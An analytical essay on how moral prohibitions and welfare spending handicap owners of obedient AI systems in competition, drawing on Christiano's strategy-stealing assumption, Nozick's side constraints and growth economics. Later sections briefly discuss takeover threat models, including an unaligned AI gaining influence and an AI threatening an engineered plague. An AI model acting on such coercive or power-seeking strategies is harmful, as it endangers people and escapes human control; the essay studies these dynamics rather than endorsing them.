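# Prohibitions and welfare spending: how two kinds of values cost their holders in competition

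## Two ways in which values cost their holder

People who compete for money, land or influence can fall behind because of their values. Some values are prohibitions. A company whose owners will not steal, pollute or lie gives up any profit those actions would have brought. Other values call for spending. A company whose owners give part of its earnings to the poor has less left for new factories. Moral philosophers have written for centuries about refraining from harm and giving help, but they have mostly asked which of the two we owe each other, not how much each one disadvantages a person who has rivals.

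Artificial intelligence has made that question more pressing, because AI systems may come to do most of the work by which firms and states compete. Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its owner intends, where the owner is the person, group or institution whose goals an obedient system pursues. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, owners would still want different things from their systems, and some of those goals would be more of an advantage in competition than others.

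### Two owners

Two hypothetical owners start with the same capital and run equally capable AI systems that carry out every instruction faithfully. One, the growth maximizer, reinvests everything it earns and accepts any profitable means. It will steal a competitor's goods if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, and it will dump waste in a river if a filter costs more than the fines. The other, the principled owner, forbids its systems to steal or pollute and sets aside part of each year's earnings for human welfare, such as medical care and a basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone).

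The principled owner's machines and plans are as good as the growth maximizer's, and its systems can find the same unguarded warehouse and work out the same way to empty it. Yet after a year the principled owner may be behind because it spent money on welfare and, separately, because it refused to steal. Its accounts would record the welfare payments but not the profit it gave up by not stealing.

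### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the idea that good values need not be a handicap. The assumption is that humans can match any strategy by which an equally resourced unaligned AI (one whose goals its makers did not intend) gains influence over the long run. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win in games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. Applied to competition for resources, the idea is that one can copy whatever a rival does to gain resources and differ from the rival only in how one uses them.

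Obedient AI makes it much easier to copy a winning strategy. An owner who could not trust its AI systems would have to pay for supervision or settle for weaker systems, and would fall behind a less cautious rival. Perfect obedience removes that disadvantage, but not the disadvantage created by the owner's own prohibitions. If the winning strategy includes theft, a principled owner's systems are able to copy it but have instructions not to, and greater obedience makes them more likely to follow those instructions. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes this as a tax that comes from the content of the values, and Christiano also comments on scruples.

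Copying can also fail for an owner with no scruples. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* shows this with a small game. Player A, then player B, may press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that the presser wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Either may instead pass or surrender, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a loss for both at 0. If B gets a turn, it will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders. It loses without any prohibition or charity, because the game is not zero-sum (one side's gain is not always the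 other's loss) and A has more to fear from both losing. Values can thus matter in a contest in ways other than prohibitions and welfare spending, though those are the two that the principled owner has chosen for itself.

### Constraints and goals

Philosophers often call a prohibition a side constraint, a term from the third chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person with a goal judges actions by how much they advance it, while a side constraint limits what the person may do in pursuit of any goal. In Nozick's account, constraints rule out some of the available actions without changing how the person ranks the rest, and the person then chooses the remaining action that does most for the goal.

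Nozick distinguishes refusing to steal from wanting to minimize theft in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates his view with a case in which someone can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, who is innocent. A person whose goal was to minimize murders would kill the fourth, but a person under a side constraint against killing would not, because the constraint governs that person's own conduct toward each individual and still applies when breaking it would save three lives. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so a gain to three of them does not compensate the fourth for losing the only life he has.

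This distinction matters a great deal when owners compete. The growth maximizer will go on stealing if it wins, so an owner whose goal was to minimize theft could conclude that a few thefts now, enough to keep the growth maximizer from winning, would mean less theft in the end. That owner can copy whatever its rival does. The principled owner cannot, because its value takes the form of a rule against stealing, even if it hates theft no more than the minimizer does.

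Nozick notes that one could disguise a constraint as a goal by giving one's own violations infinite negative weight, and he dismisses this as a gimmick. It is still a useful way to account for a constraint, because infinite weight means that no profit is large enough to justify a violation.

Constraints may not be that firm. Nozick says in the same footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints hold even when violating them would avert "catastrophic moral horror", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy faults him for never explaining why, short of such a catastrophe, rights always defeat considerations of well-being. Richard Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, argues that Nozick slides illicitly in the chapter from "to some extent" to "entirely". An owner about to lose all its influence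 to a ruthless rival might well call that a catastrophe, and a constraint with an exception for catastrophes would then give way just as keeping it became ruinous. The owner would also be tempted to treat every bad year as a catastrophe.

A second way to soften a constraint is to allow payment. In his fourth chapter, Nozick allows some violations of people's rights without their consent, provided that the violator compensates them in full. Lawyers would say that a liability rule protects such a right, whereas a property rule would require the holder's consent. The choice of rule changes what a ban on pollution costs. Under a liability rule, an owner may discharge its waste and pay the people downstream, so it can compare that payment with the profit. A strict prohibition does not let the owner pollute at any price.

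### Restraint and help

Side constraints are one kind of what philosophers call negative duties, which are duties not to do something. Positive duties require a person to act for someone else's benefit. Adam Smith drew much the same line between justice and beneficence. He wrote that one can often satisfy justice "by sitting still and doing nothing" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith*, 2022), while beneficence has to improve someone's situation and requires the giver to give something up. When Smith calls beneficence "always free" in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he means that nobody may extort it by force.

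In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, Judith Lichtenberg (2010) argues that negative duties can be as demanding as duties to help, even though inaction may seem enough to satisfy them. Duties not to kill or rob are easy for most people, who never planned to do either. But ordinary purchases and journeys now each contribute a small amount to harm far away. To stop contributing, a person would have to fly less, heat the house less, refuse clothes from sweatshops, and do the work of finding out whether the coltan in a phone is funding a war in the Congo. Lichtenberg still grants that duties not to harm are stricter in one respect: someone who has pushed a child into a pond has an additional reason to pull the child out that a bystander lacks. The strictness of a duty is therefore separate from how demanding it is.

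Her objection applies to a competing owner at least as strongly as to a shopper. An owner can obey a ban on theft by doing nothing, but then it earns nothing while its rival grows. The ban costs the owner the difference between the best thing it could have done and the best thing the ban allows. That difference is zero if the warehouse holds nothing worth taking. For a ban on pollution, it can be very large if the cheapest source of power is dirty and every AI system in the competition runs on electricity.

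Henry Shue, a political philosopher, raised a different doubt about the line between negative and positive. As Oxford University Press (2018) summarized the argument on its blog, even "negative" political rights require somebody to provide security, legal and judicial services, all of which cost money. This is a sound point about protecting rights, but an owner needs no police or budget to refrain from stealing. It takes on an expense if it also wants other people to be safe from all thieves.

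### Consumption, returns and two kinds of loss

A holder serves a consumption value by spending resources on something wanted for its own sake, such as human welfare, rather than on growth. The term carries no moral judgment, since a hospice counts as consumption and a missile factory may be an excellent investment. Reinvestment means putting earnings back into things that will earn more, such as machines, land, computer chips or research. The return is what capital earns in a year as a share of its value at the start of that year. An owner whose 100 million dollars of capital earns 10 million in a year has a return of 10%, and starts the next year with 110 million if it reinvests all the earnings.

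Some spending on people improves both their welfare and growth. Treating an injured engineer who then goes back to work may repay its cost, in which case a growth maximizer would pay for it too. Only the spending that a growth maximizer would refuse counts as the cost of a consumption value.

Whatever its source, a loss can be one-time or compounding. A one-time loss makes an owner smaller by a fixed proportion. A compounding loss lowers the owner's growth rate, so the owner shrinks relative to its rivals for as long as the loss lasts. A small compounding loss exceeds a large one-time loss if it lasts long enough. Suppose the growth maximizer earns and reinvests 10% a year. An owner that gives away half its capital on the first day and then grows at the same 10% will always be half the growth maximizer's size. An owner that gives nothing away but grows at 9% will be 91% of the growth maximizer's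 size after ten years, 63% after fifty and 40% after a hundred. It will become smaller than the owner that gave away half in the seventy-sixth year.

### Sorting the examples

Three of the values mentioned so far are mainly prohibitions and two are mainly consumption values, but most are partly the other kind as well.

| Value | Actions it rules out | Spending it may require |
|---|---|---|
| Not stealing | Taking property, data or designs without consent | None, unless the owner also protects people from other thieves |
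| Not polluting | Cheap processes that foul air or water | Cleaning up damage already done |
| Not lying | Deceiving customers, rivals or officials | Checking that public statements are true |
| A basic income | None | Regular payments to everyone |
| Medical care | Selling products that make people ill, if the aim is health in general | Doctors, drugs, hospitals |

A single moral claim can impose both kinds of cost. Shue's chapter *Security and Subsistence* defends a basic right to subsistence, which includes unpolluted air and water as well as adequate food. An owner can do its part for clean air largely by not polluting, but food for the hungry has to come out of somebody's resources. An owner that accepts the whole right therefore bears both costs, and it may be able to reduce one far more easily than the other.

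Sorting values into prohibitions and welfare spending also doesn't determine whether the loss happens once or recurs. A gift to a hospital might be a single payment or a tenth of every year's income. A ban on theft might cost an owner one warehouse, or it might shut the owner out of the most profitable line of business every year. Nor does the sorting determine how far an owner can reduce the cost, since the owner might be able to put off its welfare spending or find an honest method that earns nearly as much as the forbidden one. It therefore remains open which of the two costs compounds and which a determined owner could make cheap.

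## Theory: what spending on welfare does to an owner's growth

The long-run cost of a consumption value depends less on how much its holder spends in the first year than on how that spending grows afterwards. In the comparison here, which leaves out prohibitions, the growth maximizer and an owner that spends money on human welfare each start with a fortune of 100 and earn the same return, r, on whatever they keep invested. The welfare-spending owner can set its budget by several rules.

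### Three spending rules

Suppose the owner spends a fixed share of its wealth, c, every year. Its wealth grows at r − c while its rival's grows at r, so the owner's loss compounds, and the ratio of its wealth to the rival's falls as e^(−ct), where t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. (This assumes continuous growth, which gives slightly different figures from adding interest once a year.) The decline in the ratio doesn't depend on the return r, so the owner loses ground at the same pace in a boom as in a slump. An owner that starts with nine times its rival's wealth and spends 2% a year loses its lead after ln 9 ÷ 0.02, or about 110 years.

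Spending a fixed share of income lowers an owner's growth rate by more when returns are higher. A tenth of income is 0.5% of wealth at a 5% return and 2% at a 20% return.

Suppose the owner budgets a sum instead of a share. It spends k in the first year, and the sum grows at a rate g below r. The payment due in year t is ke^(gt), which an owner can cover by investing ke^(gt) × e^(−rt) today. Adding up these amounts over all future years gives the present value of the whole programme, k/(r − g). If k is 1 and never grows, the present value is 20 at a return of 5% and 5 at a return of 20%. At 5%, the owner could put 20 of its 100 into a separate account that pays the welfare bill forever. The other 80 would grow as fast as the rival's fortune, so the owner would stay at 80% of the rival's size. The owner therefore takes a one-time loss, which is smaller when the return is higher.

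The one-time loss gets very large as g approaches r. At a return of 5% and a g of 4%, a series of payments that starts at 1 has a present value of 100, which is the entire fortune. This owner is in the same position as one that spends 1% of its wealth every year, because 1% of a fortune growing at 4% also grows at 4%. Spending any fixed share of wealth every year forever, however small the share, has a present value equal to the whole fortune.

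Finally, the owner might spend nothing until some later date. Until then it is indistinguishable from a growth maximizer and loses nothing. Waiting also reduces the present value of the eventual cost. At a return of 5%, a programme of 1 a year has a present value of about 1.6 if it starts in fifty years, rather than 20 if it starts now. But nobody receives any help for fifty years, or for far longer if the owner means to wait until people have settled space.

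The table gives the welfare-spending owner's size as a percentage of the growth maximizer's.

| Spending rule | After 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of wealth every year, at any return | 90% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 a year, at a return of 5% | 92% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 a year, at a return of 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Nothing before year 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

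At a return of 5%, the first two rules are hard to tell apart for a decade, so an owner could easily adopt the ruinous one thinking it was the cheap one.

### The most patient household

Economists have studied much the same contest as a question about patience. A person's discount rate is how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) considered families that live forever and differ only in their discount rates. A family keeps saving, and its income rises, if its discount rate is below the interest rate. Families with discount rates above the interest rate run down their capital and then borrow, until they have barely enough to live on. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

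Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the greatest conceivable satisfaction, which he assumed every person could reach on a finite income. The thrifty families stop accumulating once they reach it, whereas a growth maximizer has no level at which it would stop.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture that doesn't rely on bliss. Households in Becker's model live forever, earn wages and may not borrow against future wages. In the long run the interest rate settles at the discount rate of the most patient household. At that rate every other household prefers to spend what it has, so the most patient one comes to own all the capital and the rest live on their wages. An owner that feels the urgency of present suffering behaves like one of the impatient households, because money spent on a clinic reduces its fortune as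 much as money spent on a yacht. In Becker's economy it could still live on wages, but wages would offer little support where AI systems did most of the work.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that owners live forever. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) built a model in which some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Patient people are still richer on average, but they do not end up with all the wealth, because their heirs may be impatient. Human families are more like this model than like Becker's, but an institution whose AI systems followed the same instructions for centuries would be more like Becker's household.

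### Saving against forecasting

An owner can also gain on its rivals by predicting better than they do, though this makes up for low saving only to a point. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley describe their 1992 result on traders who follow fixed rules about how much of their wealth to save and how to divide their savings among assets. Each asset pays out only if a particular event occurs, so buying one is a bet on that event. If a single trader has the highest saving rate and spreads its bets according to the true probabilities, that trader eventually holds all the wealth. But a rational trader who saves too little can lose everything to an irrational one.

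In the later result, from *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), traders choose how much to save and how to bet according to their own preferences. Whether a trader survives then depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on appetite for risk. The theorem assumes that traders live forever, that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and that no trader could be made better off without making another worse off. Markets meet this last condition if they are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event.

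For the simple case in which every period is an independent draw, like a coin toss, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

s = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader puts on satisfaction next year relative to this year. I measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that its consumption shrinks towards zero.

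In their leading example, where traders have logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction), a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth in every period. That fraction is the c of the first spending rule, so we can use the index to compare the effects of welfare spending and bad forecasting. Suppose two owners bet every year on a fair coin. One spends 3% of its wealth a year and knows that the coin is fair. The other spends 1% and believes that heads has a 60% chance. The second owner's mistake lowers its index by ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), and the first owner's extra spending lowers its index by log 0.99 − log 0.97. Both equal 0.0204 to four decimal places. But if the second owner buys a better forecasting system and learns that the coin is fair, the first owner will vanish. Owners with equally capable AI systems are in roughly that situation,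 because they differ only in their spending.

These conclusions depend on the assumption of bounded resources, which does not hold if owners' fortunes grow without limit. They also depend on complete markets, which real markets are not. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, rational traders can be driven out of the market by saving too little, because they consume more now when over-optimistic traders bid up asset prices. They also report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximizing the expected present value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses eventually exhausts. A fixed welfare budget has a similar weakness, because the payments do not shrink after a bad year. The formula k/(r − g) leaves out this risk of ruin because it assumes a steady return.

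### Patience without selfishness

Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection favours patience rather than greed. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, and would be foolish to begin by making people happy while the other expanded unchecked. Patient investors, however, accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. In politics, people who care what government looks like in a century will use their influence for that and let others have today's victories.

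Christiano gave two reasons why history does not look much like this. Animals, and to a large extent human organisations, do not plan backwards from distant goals. They also cannot pass on their values intact. For example, a foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its values back towards those of the population it hires from. Machine intelligence might remove both obstacles. One commenter doubted that people would build machines with stable values in time, or that such machines would be efficient enough to compete. Christiano expected the transition to go well, but put the probability above 50%, not as high as 90%.

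The argument helps an altruistic owner that cares about people who will live centuries from now, since that owner can postpone all its welfare spending, but it does not help one that cares about people who are sick today. The competitive effect depends on when the beneficiaries need the money, not on whether they are the owner or others.

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) disputes each of the premises that lead Christiano to expect a good future. Crawford models groups of people that spread at different rates, and the same arithmetic applies to fortunes that grow at different rates. If people who care about the long term and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population, with a propagation rate of 1.5 against 1 for everyone else, they make up about 60% after ten years. But if fanatics who care just as much about the future start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8,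 Christiano's allies peak at just over 20% and then decline. Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep up such a rate forever. Still, selection for patience favors patient fanatics as much as patient people who are kind, and Crawford adds that fanatics are more likely to seize power ruthlessly and to violate side constraints.

Crawford also questions whether patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. Someone who cares about the distant future and knows how uncertain it is has good reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic. But a person with short-term aims may change institutions for generations without considering the long-term effects, as in Crawford's example of Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Even if patient people of goodwill had all the influence, they might fail to align their AI systems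 or fix in place values they would later regret.

These objections to Christiano's optimism are fair, but they do less to weaken the arithmetic of spending, which is not about whether the winner would be good. Crawford does establish that growth rates decide the contest only if nobody ends it early, by force or by an irreversible decision.

### Dividing 99% of the world

In his essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano gave a numerical example. Unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, but the AI devotes all of its resources to influencing the future and the humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The humans therefore spend 9.9% of the world's resources on influence and the AI spends 1%, which gives the AI about 9% of the influence. Christiano rounded this to 10%. He described it as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggested that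 the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

The advantage is one-time if the humans divide their wealth only once, with 89.1 for the present and 9.9 for the future. The 9.9 then grows as fast as the AI's 1, so the humans keep 91% of the influence indefinitely. The present generation also need not spend its 89.1 immediately. At a 5% return, it could spend about 4.5 a year forever.

Alternatively, the humans might keep everything in one fund and spend nine tenths of its income every year. The fund then grows at 0.5% a year while the AI's grows at 5%. The humans' lead of 99 to 1 disappears in about 102 years, and after two centuries the AI holds almost 99% of the total. The humans can spend about 4.5 on the present in the first year under either arrangement, but they lose nearly all of their influence with a single fund, compared with a tenth under the first arrangement.

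Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied in the comments that treating the loss as one-time was "too glib". Dai argued that if people would wish on reflection that they had given the long term more weight, even a one-time loss could mean missing much of what the universe has to offer. Dai was also unsure that the loss would happen only once, because human values may be time-inconsistent. A person may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then put it off again when the year comes.

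This second doubt seems more serious. If each generation sets aside a tenth of what it has for the future, and the next generation treats that tenth as its own and sets aside a tenth of it, the AI has 9% of the influence after the first division, 50% after the second and 91% after the third, not counting what is kept for consumption. Each generation believes it is making the only division. Christiano conceded the related point that people might neglect the long-term future, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and agreed that this probably belonged on the list of ways strategy-stealing fails.

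### The cost of ending extreme poverty

Christiano's figure of nine tenths for the present was only an illustration, and keeping people out of destitution would take far less. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) estimate that cash payments could reduce extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population for $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. They count people as extremely poor if they live on less than $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries.

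The estimate takes into account that governments do not know who is poor. If they knew every household's exact shortfall, they could cover them all for 0.08% of world output. In practice they have to rely on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of, so some of the money goes to people who do not need it. Sahoo and colleagues used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to work out which payments would achieve the most with such limited information. In those countries the cost came to $211 billion a year, four times what it would be with perfect information but only 19% of the cost of a universal basic income set at the poverty line. An earlier version (Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), with data from 23 countries, put the worldwide cost at roughly 0.3% of world output, so adding countries has hardly changed the estimate.

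To compare this with the spending rules, we can assume that one owner holds all the world's capital and that all output is a return on that capital, which might be nearly true if machines did almost all the work. A fortune of 100 at a return of 5% produces 5 a year, and ending extreme poverty would take 0.28% of that, or 0.014. If the yearly payment never grows, the present value of all the payments is 0.014 ÷ 0.05, or 0.28, so ending extreme poverty forever would leave the owner's fortune 0.28% smaller than if it had ignored the poor. Even if the payments rose in step with output, so that the loss compounded, they would take only 0.014% of wealth a year, and a 9-to-1 lead over a rival would last about 15,700 years.

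A smaller owner, with 1% of the world's capital, would have to give up 28% of its income to do the whole job alone. Even if the sum never grew, paying it would cost the owner 28% of its fortune. The cost to each owner therefore depends a good deal on how many share it. The estimate covers only cash for the very poorest and leaves out most of what people mean by welfare, including the medical care that the principled owner wants to provide.

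### Whether wants rise with wealth

The calculation for a fixed sum depends on the poverty line staying where it is, and there are signs that it will not. Sumner and Yusuf (2024), in *New estimates of the cost of ending poverty and its global distribution*, compare the poverty lines that countries set for themselves. The median is $2.15 a day in low-income countries, $3.63 in lower-middle-income countries, $6.85 in upper-middle-income countries and $24.36 in high-income countries. The lines rise with national income, so they evidently do not reflect one fixed list of human needs. International standards have also moved, and the newer line of $3.00 a day, at 2021 prices, raises Sahoo and colleagues' cost estimate by 64%.

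The cost of ending poverty rises faster than the poverty line, because a higher line counts more people as poor and widens the gap for everyone already below it. Sumner and Yusuf put the direct cost at $67 billion a year with the line at $2.15 a day and $324 billion with the line at $3.65, so raising the line by 70% makes the cost nearly five times as high. They argue for the higher line, partly because $2.15 a day may not be enough for basic health care and schooling.

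An owner's wants can rise without turning a one-time loss into a compounding one, as long as its spending grows more slowly than its fortune. If an owner starts by spending a share s of its income, and the spending then grows at a fraction f of the rate r, the one-time loss is s/(1 − f) of its fortune. For the owner of all the world's capital, s is 0.28%, so the loss is 0.56% if spending grows half as fast as r and 2.8% if it grows nine tenths as fast. If f reaches 1, the formula no longer applies and the loss compounds.

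Some standards have an f of 1 by design. As Sumner and Yusuf note, rich countries generally use relative poverty lines, which are usually a fixed proportion of a typical income. Such a line rises only as fast as typical incomes, which may grow much more slowly than the fortunes of AI owners. If owners earn 20% a year while ordinary incomes and the welfare budget grow by 3%, a stream of payments that starts at 1 has a present value of only about 6. Welfare spending becomes a problem for the owners' growth if people judge their own standard of living against the owners' wealth, or if the owners decide that everybody deserves a constant share of it.

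There are also wants with no upper limit. Christiano, writing about his own values in 2013, held that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. On that view, an owner never reaches anything like Ramsey's bliss and can always find a worthy use for more money. But the owner can postpone this spending and lose nothing in the meantime, because people who do not exist yet are not waiting for treatment. A sick person cannot wait, but the cost of treating one person does not usually rise just because the owner has grown richer.

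The effect of a basic income on an owner's growth depends on how the payments are set. If the owner promises everyone enough to buy food, shelter and other specified goods, its payments grow with the population and with prices, and a fast-growing owner suffers a one-time loss. If it instead promises everyone an equal share of 2% of its wealth each year, its growth slows and it will lose a 9-to-1 lead in 110 years, even if the two promises cost the same at the start.

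## Theory: what a prohibition does to an owner's return

A prohibition removes some of the projects an owner could choose, so it lowers the owner's return only if it removes the one the owner would have picked.

Suppose the most profitable project is a polluting factory that returns 8% a year, and the best clean one returns 7.5%. An owner that will not pollute has a return gap of 0.5 percentage points. The return gap is the best yearly return available without the prohibition minus the best available with it. The prohibition is binding because it excludes the project the owner would otherwise have chosen. If the clean factory returned 8.1%, a growth maximizer would build it too, so the prohibition would be non-binding and would cost nothing, however strongly the owner disapproved of pollution.

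Mathematicians use "binding" a little differently. In USMA's *Lesson 52* (2025), notes for a course at the US Military Academy, a constraint is binding if its two sides are equal at the best solution. By that definition, a ban on pollution would bind even an owner with no wish to pollute, because its pollution would equal the limit of zero. The narrower meaning is more useful for analyzing competition, because a rule that doesn't change what an owner does costs it nothing.

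### The price of a small exception

Returns usually fall as more money goes into one line of business. Suppose an owner has 100 dollars and can earn 7.5 cents a year on every dollar in clean projects. The first dollar in a polluting project earns 9.5 cents, and each further dollar earns 0.04 cents less than the one before. Putting x dollars into the polluting project then adds roughly this much to the owner's yearly income, in dollars:

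0.02x − 0.0002x²

The sum is largest at x = 50, where it is 50 cents. A growth maximizer would therefore put half its money into pollution and earn $8, while an owner with a strict ban would earn $7.50. The return gap is again 0.5 percentage points.

Suppose the owner replaces the ban with a limit of L dollars on what it puts into pollution. If L is below 50, the owner will put in the full L dollars, and raising the limit by one dollar would earn it another 0.02 − 0.0004L dollars a year. This gain from loosening the rule by one unit is called the rule's shadow price. It is 2 cents under a total ban, 1 cent when L is 25, and zero once L reaches 50 and the rule stops binding.

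The return gap measures the cost of the whole ban, and the shadow price measures the gain from relaxing it slightly. The first exceptions bring the largest gains. An owner that allowed itself 25 dollars of pollution, half of what a growth maximizer would choose, would recover 37.5 of the 50 cents it had been losing. Someone who holds a side constraint in Nozick's strict sense will refuse such an exception, whatever the gain, but can still use the shadow price to identify which rule it would be most valuable to find a way to live with.

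### When the loss compounds

An owner that earns 7.5% while its rival earns 8% falls behind as fast as one that earns 8% and gives away 0.5% of its wealth each year. The formula for yearly spending therefore applies, with the return gap in place of c. A 9-to-1 lead lasts about 2,200 years if the gap is 0.1 percentage points, 440 years if it is 0.5 points and 44 years if it is 5 points.

These losses compound because the forbidden option grows with the owner's fortune. An owner ten times as rich could build ten times as many polluting factories, so refusing to build them costs ten times as much. Forgoing a single opportunity sets the owner back only once. If the growth maximizer robs one warehouse and becomes 5% richer, the owner that refused will be about 95% of the maximizer's size from then on.

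Forgoing a theft that could be repeated every year can amount to a one-time loss. Suppose the growth maximizer has 100, earns 5%, and can steal 1 a year, however rich it becomes. Like a fixed welfare budget of 1 a year, the thefts have a present value of 20. If the thief reinvests the proceeds, it ends up as if it had started with 120, and an abstainer that also started with 100 settles at 83% of its size. The abstainer keeps falling further behind only if the amount stolen each year grows as fast as the owners' wealth.

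The gap in returns can also narrow over time. If it starts at 0.5 percentage points and halves every fifty years, a 9-to-1 lead shrinks and levels off at about 6.3 to 1. An owner can therefore keep its lead without eliminating the gap, as long as the gap shrinks quickly enough.

An owner chooses its own spending rate, but the return gap from a prohibition depends on technology and rivals. An owner that gives away 2% of its wealth can cut that to 1% after a bad decade. An owner that refuses to pollute has no such control over its gap. If a rival's engineers discover a dirty process that widens the gap from 0.5 points to 5, a lead that would have lasted 440 years will last 44, although the owner has changed nothing. A cheap new solar panel might instead close the gap suddenly, as would a law that bound every rival to the same rule.

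### Theft and decisive moves

The return gap includes only what an owner could have gained by breaking its rule. It is therefore a poor measure of how a prohibition on theft affects an owner, because theft by others also takes from the owner who abstains.

Suppose the principled owner has 90, the growth maximizer has 10, and each could steal 1% of the other's wealth every year. By refusing to steal, the principled owner forgoes 0.1 in the first year, or 0.11% of its wealth. The growth maximizer does steal, and the 0.9 it takes in the first year adds 9% to its own wealth. The principled owner therefore loses its lead after 59 years, whereas a gap of 0.11% a year would take almost 2,000 years to erase it.

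Stealing back would not help the principled owner much. If both owners stole at the same rate, their fortunes would still drift towards equality, and after 59 years the principled owner would have 62% of the total, compared with 50% if it didn't steal. Most of the damage comes from the rival's theft, which the owner can guard against without breaking its rule against stealing. If guards who stopped every theft cost 0.2% of the owner's wealth each year, its lead would last about 1,100 years.

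Christiano accepts that an agent with no scruples about how it acquires resources could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Christiano still tentatively expects the effect to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering and defending resources. The example of the guards supports that view for theft, as long as defence costs little.

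Other forbidden acts can decide a conflict outright. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of an opening for a surprise attack that would give the attacker everything, and only the growth maximizer would attack. Both owners earn the same return until the opening comes, but the principled owner has a 50% chance of losing everything within 69 years, whether its lead is 9 to 1 or 9,000 to 1. To protect itself, it would have to make the attack less likely to succeed, since earning more would not help.

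Threats can work similarly. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1% of the world's influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99% cannot copy the strategy. In another, an AI that cares only about paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague, which would kill humans but not the AI. Part of the AI's advantage comes from human fragility, and that part would remain even if the humans were willing to use plagues too.

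It is hard to say how common such moves will be. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises the possibility that someone with very few resources could destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The commenter puts the chance that defenders will mostly have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. Carlsmith often hears people say they are sure of this, and their confidence surprises him. If attackers have the advantage, an owner could lose far more from a prohibition on striking first than from any prohibition that only lowers its return.

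### Several rules at once

Most principled people have more than one principle, and two rules together can cost much more than the sum of what each costs alone. Suppose an owner can generate electricity with a coal plant that returns 8%, a dam that returns 7.9% but would drive a village off its land, or a solar farm that returns 6%.

| Rules the owner keeps | What it builds | Return gap |
|---|---|---|
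| None | Coal plant | 0 |
| No pollution | Dam | 0.1 points |
| No evictions | Coal plant | 0 |
| No pollution and no evictions | Solar farm | 2 points |

The separate costs add up to 0.1 points, but the two rules together cost twenty times as much. A 9-to-1 lead therefore lasts 110 years, rather than the 2,200 that the summed costs would imply. Each rule is cheap on its own only because the owner can still use the method that the other rule prohibits, so an owner that tests its rules one at a time could conclude that it can easily afford them all.

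Starting with an owner that follows both rules gives the opposite impression. It would gain 2 points by dropping only the rule against pollution, or 1.9 by dropping only the rule against evictions, so each rule appears to cause nearly the whole loss.

Rules can also overlap. If the only project more profitable than the solar farm were a coal plant on stolen land, a rule against pollution and a rule against theft would each exclude it, so keeping both would cost no more than keeping one. But a long moral code is likely to contain some expensive rules, because people barred from one way of making a profit tend to turn to the next most profitable, which is often forbidden too.

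### Working around a rule

An owner can shrink the gap by moving into a business where the prohibition has little effect. A ban on pollution, for example, costs a steelmaker a great deal and an insurer very little. Moving is easiest for a small owner. Someone with 1% of the world's capital could put all of it into insurance, but someone with 90% has to own steel mills as well or leave steel to the growth maximizer. Growth maximizers may also narrow the gap themselves. If they have plenty of capital, they will build dirty mills until the price of steel falls and the mills earn no more than insurance does. The records of investment funds that exclude whole industries give some idea of how often this happens.

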